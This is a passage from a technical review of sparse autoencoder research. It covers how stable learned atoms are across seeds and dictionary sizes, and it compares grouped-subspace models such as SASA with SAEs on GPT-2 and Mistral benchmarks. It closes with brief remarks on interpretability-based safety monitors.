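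The largest of these comparisons, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), used 96 seeds to train TopK SAEs with 16,384 atoms on layer 7 of GPT-2. Two atoms from different runs counted as a match if their cosine was at least 0.7. About half of the atoms had a match in at least 95% of runs, and a tenth had one in at most 5%. Removing some of the stable atoms damaged the reconstruction more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

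When the researchers repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable group collapsed. The agreement on the trained model therefore reflects something GPT-2 learned and is not just an artifact of the SAE.

The type of SAE makes a large difference:

| SAE | Atoms active at once | Variance explained | Stable atoms | Unstable atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with $\ell_1$ penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
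| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |

The most stable SAE is the one with the $\ell_1$ penalty, even though that penalty in theory favours splitting a plane into extra atoms. Every run that reaches the lowest penalty for the weekday circle will have the same seven atoms, so atoms can be perfectly reproducible and still be pieces of a two-dimensional feature.

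### Why runs disagree

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that instability can arise when concepts lie on manifolds, because many sets of atoms cover the same manifold equally well. A TopK SAE that can use several atoms at once can represent a plane equally well with one basis or a rotated one. The table gives this some support, since the unstable share of TopK atoms more than doubles as the number of active atoms rises from 32 to 80. Paulo and Belrose also found less overlap when they allowed more active atoms.

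But two runs that cover the same circle with differently rotated sets of atoms would usually pass the tests above. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46°. If each run covers the plane with four evenly spaced atoms, every atom in one run is within 45° of an atom in the other, however the two sets are rotated. With seven atoms per run, the cosine between an atom and its closest match is at least 0.90, so finer tiling makes the atoms look more reproducible.

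The tiling explanation works better for features with more dimensions. Suppose each run represents a six-dimensional feature with twelve atoms, which are the six directions of a randomly rotated orthogonal basis and their opposites. Only about 48% of the atoms in one run would then have a counterpart in the other with cosine similarity above 0.7. Uneven coverage could also produce mismatches in a plane. The tiling explanation is therefore possible, but the simple circles that motivate it are unlikely to cause most of the disagreement.

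Runs can also disagree when every feature is one-dimensional. Song and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial data built from 80 sparse directions. With 160 atoms, a TopK SAE recovered the true directions well, with an average cosine of 0.95, but agreement between two runs was only 0.77 because the data did not determine the directions of the spare atoms. With 80 atoms for 800 true directions, agreement fell to 0.60 because different runs could leave out different features. A real SAE may have both problems, with too many atoms for common features and too few for rare ones.

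Too little training explains another part of the instability. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens from Gemma 2 2B. For one type of SAE, the share of atoms that closely matched the reference rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. But more data doesn't seem to remove the problem completely. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setup, the unstable share fell early in training and then levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens.

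Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between SAEs to the loss function, which has many local optima where training can stop. SAEs could therefore disagree even if the best solution were unique. This explanation is hard to separate from the others because nobody knows how close a trained SAE is to the best one.

The unstable atoms don't look much like the familiar manifolds. They are active less often than stable ones, and 39% of their automatic descriptions mention a substring, compared with 11% for stable atoms. Typical examples respond to words that start with "wr" or "Tro". Spelling may have its own geometry, as the "-ore" rhyme curve suggests, but one would also expect an SAE to learn fragments of rare words inconsistently if it had too few atoms for them.

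### Whether subspaces come back

Gerasimov and colleagues also tested whether the unstable atoms occupy the same part of activation space in every run. They took the main directions spanned by the unstable atoms in one SAE and measured how much of the unstable atoms in an SAE from another run lay in the span of those directions. The directions captured almost as much as the second SAE's own main directions did.

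The subspaces do agree, but they are large, with an effective rank of about 450 to 500 out of GPT-2's 768 dimensions. On average, a random vector would have 59% of its squared length in any given 450-dimensional subspace. The result shows that unstable atoms are not scattered at random, but it is little evidence about whether a two-dimensional weekday plane or a six-dimensional block would be recovered again.

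For a synthetic test with a smaller subspace, they built 32-dimensional data from 100 on-off features, with the directions of 20 confined to one plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 consistently, but atoms for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The subspace spanned by the inconsistent atoms was still more similar between runs than expected by chance.

This shows that individual atoms can be unstable while the subspace they share is partly reproducible. But the plane in this test contains 20 separate one-dimensional features that happen to share two dimensions, so finding it again is not evidence that the plane is the right unit. Rotation within the plane can't fully explain the result, because atoms spread evenly around it would nearly all pass the 0.7 test. Some of the learned atoms probably pointed partly out of the plane.

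A more direct test would be to train a block model with several seeds, pair the blocks across seeds, and measure the angles between paired subspaces. The measure should ignore rotations inside a block, which don't change the subspace, and allow for blocks that include spare dimensions. It would also need a baseline, because two wide blocks overlap somewhat by chance.

Stability needs to be measured directly, because SAEs with similar benchmark scores can learn different atoms. Ghosh and colleagues found that SAEs trained on 25 or 50 million tokens reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference, even though most of their atoms had no close match in it.

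### Changing the size of the dictionary

The uniqueness theorem for ISA fixes the number of units as well as their location. If SAEs had the same property, adding atoms to a large enough dictionary would gain nothing. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested this on GPT-2 with eight SAEs ranging from 768 to 98,304 atoms. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete and its units cannot be divided further.

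To test completeness, the researchers moved atoms from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If an atom improved the reconstruction, it carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it made the reconstruction worse, it mostly duplicated existing atoms, and the researchers could swap it for those. Atoms whose closest match in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity below 0.7 tended to add information. Of the 1,536 atoms in the second-smallest SAE, 657 fell below this threshold. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and its closest matches in the smallest SAE had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3.

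Enlarging an SAE's dictionary doesn't eliminate all of its reconstruction errors. In *Towards More Interpretable AI With Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels (2025) found that the tokens SAEs reconstruct poorly are mostly the same across different sizes and sparsities. Engels suggests that SAEs systematically miss some subspaces, possibly ones that hold features active on a large share of tokens.

To test whether atoms are indivisible, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 atoms of a large one. This "meta-SAE" approximated each atom as a combination of about four directions from a dictionary of 2,304, and explained 55% of the variance. It split an atom for Albert Einstein into parts that included ones representing scientists, famous people and German. Given only the descriptions of an atom's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right atom from five options 73% of the time, compared with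 20% by chance.

These results are strong evidence against treating the atoms of any one SAE as the network's basic units, but weaker evidence that those units are planes. The Einstein atom looks like a combination of several one-dimensional features, as with Smith's nine coloured shapes, which are built from six properties. Atoms that cover different directions in one plane would also decompose, since a few directions can reproduce all seven weekday atoms. A meta-SAE can show that an atom has parts, but not whether those parts are separate one-dimensional features or directions within a single subspace.

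Size is also a problem for block models. In Fel and colleagues' tests on DINOv3, the best block width shrank as the dictionary grew.

### Blocks and atoms on the same benchmarks

Even if neither kind of unit is canonical, one may be more useful. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* compares SASA with three types of SAE on GPT-2. All the autoencoders were trained on 300 million tokens and had 24,576 decoder columns and about 120 active coordinates per token, which SASA arranged as 20 groups of six.

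Several of the tests measure absorption. Suppose an SAE has one atom for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". Using both for "lion" takes an extra active atom, so training can build the first-letter information into the "lion" atom and leave the general atom inactive. Someone using the general atom to find words that start with L would then miss "lion". Full absorption is the share of cases where all the main units for a feature fall below a threshold while another unit carries much of the information. Mean absorption also counts partial cases.

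| Test on GPT-2 | SASA | Best SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Full first-letter absorption (lower is better) | 8.7% | 21.4% |
| Mean absorption for concept families (lower is better) | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Identifying the member of a family | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Next-token prediction preserved | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Accuracy of automatic descriptions | 83.2% | 88.4% |

For the concept families, which include weekdays, months, countries and colours, Dalili and Mahdavi scored each SASA group as one unit but each SAE atom separately. This favours SASA, because a group that contains all seven weekdays gets credit for Tuesday whichever of its coordinates represents it, whereas an SAE with one atom per day can be marked as missing Tuesday when a different atom represents it. The first-letter test is fairer in this respect because it scores single coordinates in every model.

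The effect of group width supports the same conclusion. When Dalili and Mahdavi reduced the groups from six dimensions to two, mean family absorption rose from 23.9% to 43.4%, close to the best SAE, while mean first-letter absorption rose only from 11.3% to 13.9%. Wide groups are therefore essential to the family result, but most of the first-letter result must come from something else. It may arise because a group can use its second coordinate without further penalty. It may also reflect differences in training, since SASA had normalised inputs and a gradual warm-up that the SAEs lacked, although the budgets matched.

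The member test asks which weekday, month or country a text mentions. For each family, the researchers chose the one SASA group, or up to six SAE atoms, that best detected the family as a whole, then trained a linear classifier on their activations. A ring suits this test well because two coordinates can separate all twelve months, while six atoms that each respond to one month can't distinguish the other six. The result is good evidence that a SASA group keeps the values of a concept together, but it doesn't show that the SAE lacks the information, since a researcher could use more than six atoms.

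The tradeoff is that SASA reconstructs activations less accurately than the best SAE. The preserved-prediction score compares GPT-2's next-token loss on reconstructed activations with its loss on the original ones, and 100% means that reconstruction does not increase the loss. SASA falls 1.3 points short of 100%, about four times the shortfall of the best SAE.

On Mistral 7B, full first-letter absorption was 4.4% with SASA and 17.0% with the SAE from the 2024 search by Engels and colleagues. Mean absorption was 25.9% with SASA and 66.1% with that SAE. The SAE differs from SASA in size and sparsity, and only the GPT-2 comparison had matched budgets.

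### The case for single directions

A direction gives a researcher one number. The researcher can label the direction by reading the texts where that number is high, build an alarm by picking a threshold, and steer the model by adding more of the direction. A block gives several numbers at once, and the lower score for automatic descriptions suggests that this makes blocks harder to describe. For example, any short label for the GPT-2 group that responds to weekdays, months, years and seasons has to be vague.

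A block's length is also a single number, and it can be used to detect the concept as a whole. Detecting Mondays in particular requires a boundary inside the block, and the simplest boundary is a direction with a threshold. Steering can also use a single direction within a block. Dalili and Mahdavi raised the probability that Mistral would name a month from 5.6% to 78.7% by adding one vector from the month group's subspace. On prompts where a month was likely, removing the whole subspace lowered that probability from 86.1% to 40.9%. Vectors from the weekday group and random vectors had little effect, but these controls don't show whether a well-chosen SAE atom would have worked as well. In practice, a block may be most useful for finding the right direction within it.

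A label that predicts when an atom is active doesn't show that the atom is a unit of the network. Gerasimov and colleagues found that atoms from SAEs trained on the random GPT-2 could still get high scores for their descriptions, although most of the atoms didn't reappear in other runs.

Another objection is that the axes inside a block are arbitrary, so its individual coordinates have no meaning. Dalili and Mahdavi accept this and say that interpreting a group often still depends on manual inspection. But distances and angles inside a block don't depend on the axes, and a researcher who knows the concept can fit meaningful axes, as Engels and colleagues did with their circular probe. When an SAE represents a plane with two or three atoms, its axes may be just as arbitrary, but the output doesn't indicate this.

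Block size is another setting that users can get wrong. SAE users already have to choose a dictionary size, which also changes the units, but they all share the same block size, which is in effect one. In the synthetic tests, SASA's penalty on unused dimensions only partly removed the need to guess the block size. The family-absorption advantage, however, held with both 24,576 and 49,152 columns at every sparsity that Dalili and Mahdavi tried, so it doesn't depend on one particular dictionary size.

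Existing tools also favour atoms. Researchers have published large collections of trained SAEs, dashboards for browsing their atoms, and a standard set of tests called SAEBench. These can be adapted to blocks, but researchers must decide whether to score a group or its coordinates, and the absorption tests show how much that choice can matter. Until they agree on which to score, comparisons between blocks and atoms will be easier to dispute than comparisons between two SAEs.

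Researchers can train an ordinary SAE and group its atoms later, for example with Ising couplings. This keeps published SAEs useful and lets researchers choose different groups for each project. However, grouping can't recover information that the SAE didn't capture.

Instability is not a decisive argument against atoms either. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled atoms from many runs, kept the ones that reappeared most often, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE. Its atoms were slightly easier to describe and slightly better for detecting concepts, but it did slightly worse on two tests that remove selected atoms. This method requires training several SAEs but still uses single directions as the unit.

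### What safety work needs

Much practical safety work doesn't need a complete list of units of either kind. Lindsey's December 2026 update says Anthropic's interpretability team is shifting from trying to explain networks fully, which has proved difficult, to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text have been more tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on them, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

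A monitor of this kind has to catch bad behaviour without too many false alarms, which it can do whether weekdays are one unit or seven. It may not need an SAE to detect a known concept. Engels compared linear probes trained on SAE coefficients with probes trained on the original activations, and the results on generalisation and the amount of data needed were negative for SAEs. A block model would also have to beat probes trained on the original activations.

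Completeness matters more for claims that something is absent. Paulo and Belrose mention the hope of listing every feature in a model and using the list to check, for example, that the model will never lie. A list that omits features can't support that conclusion, and both the seed and the size experiments show that a single SAE omits many. Switching from atoms to blocks would not fix this, because a block model can also omit features.
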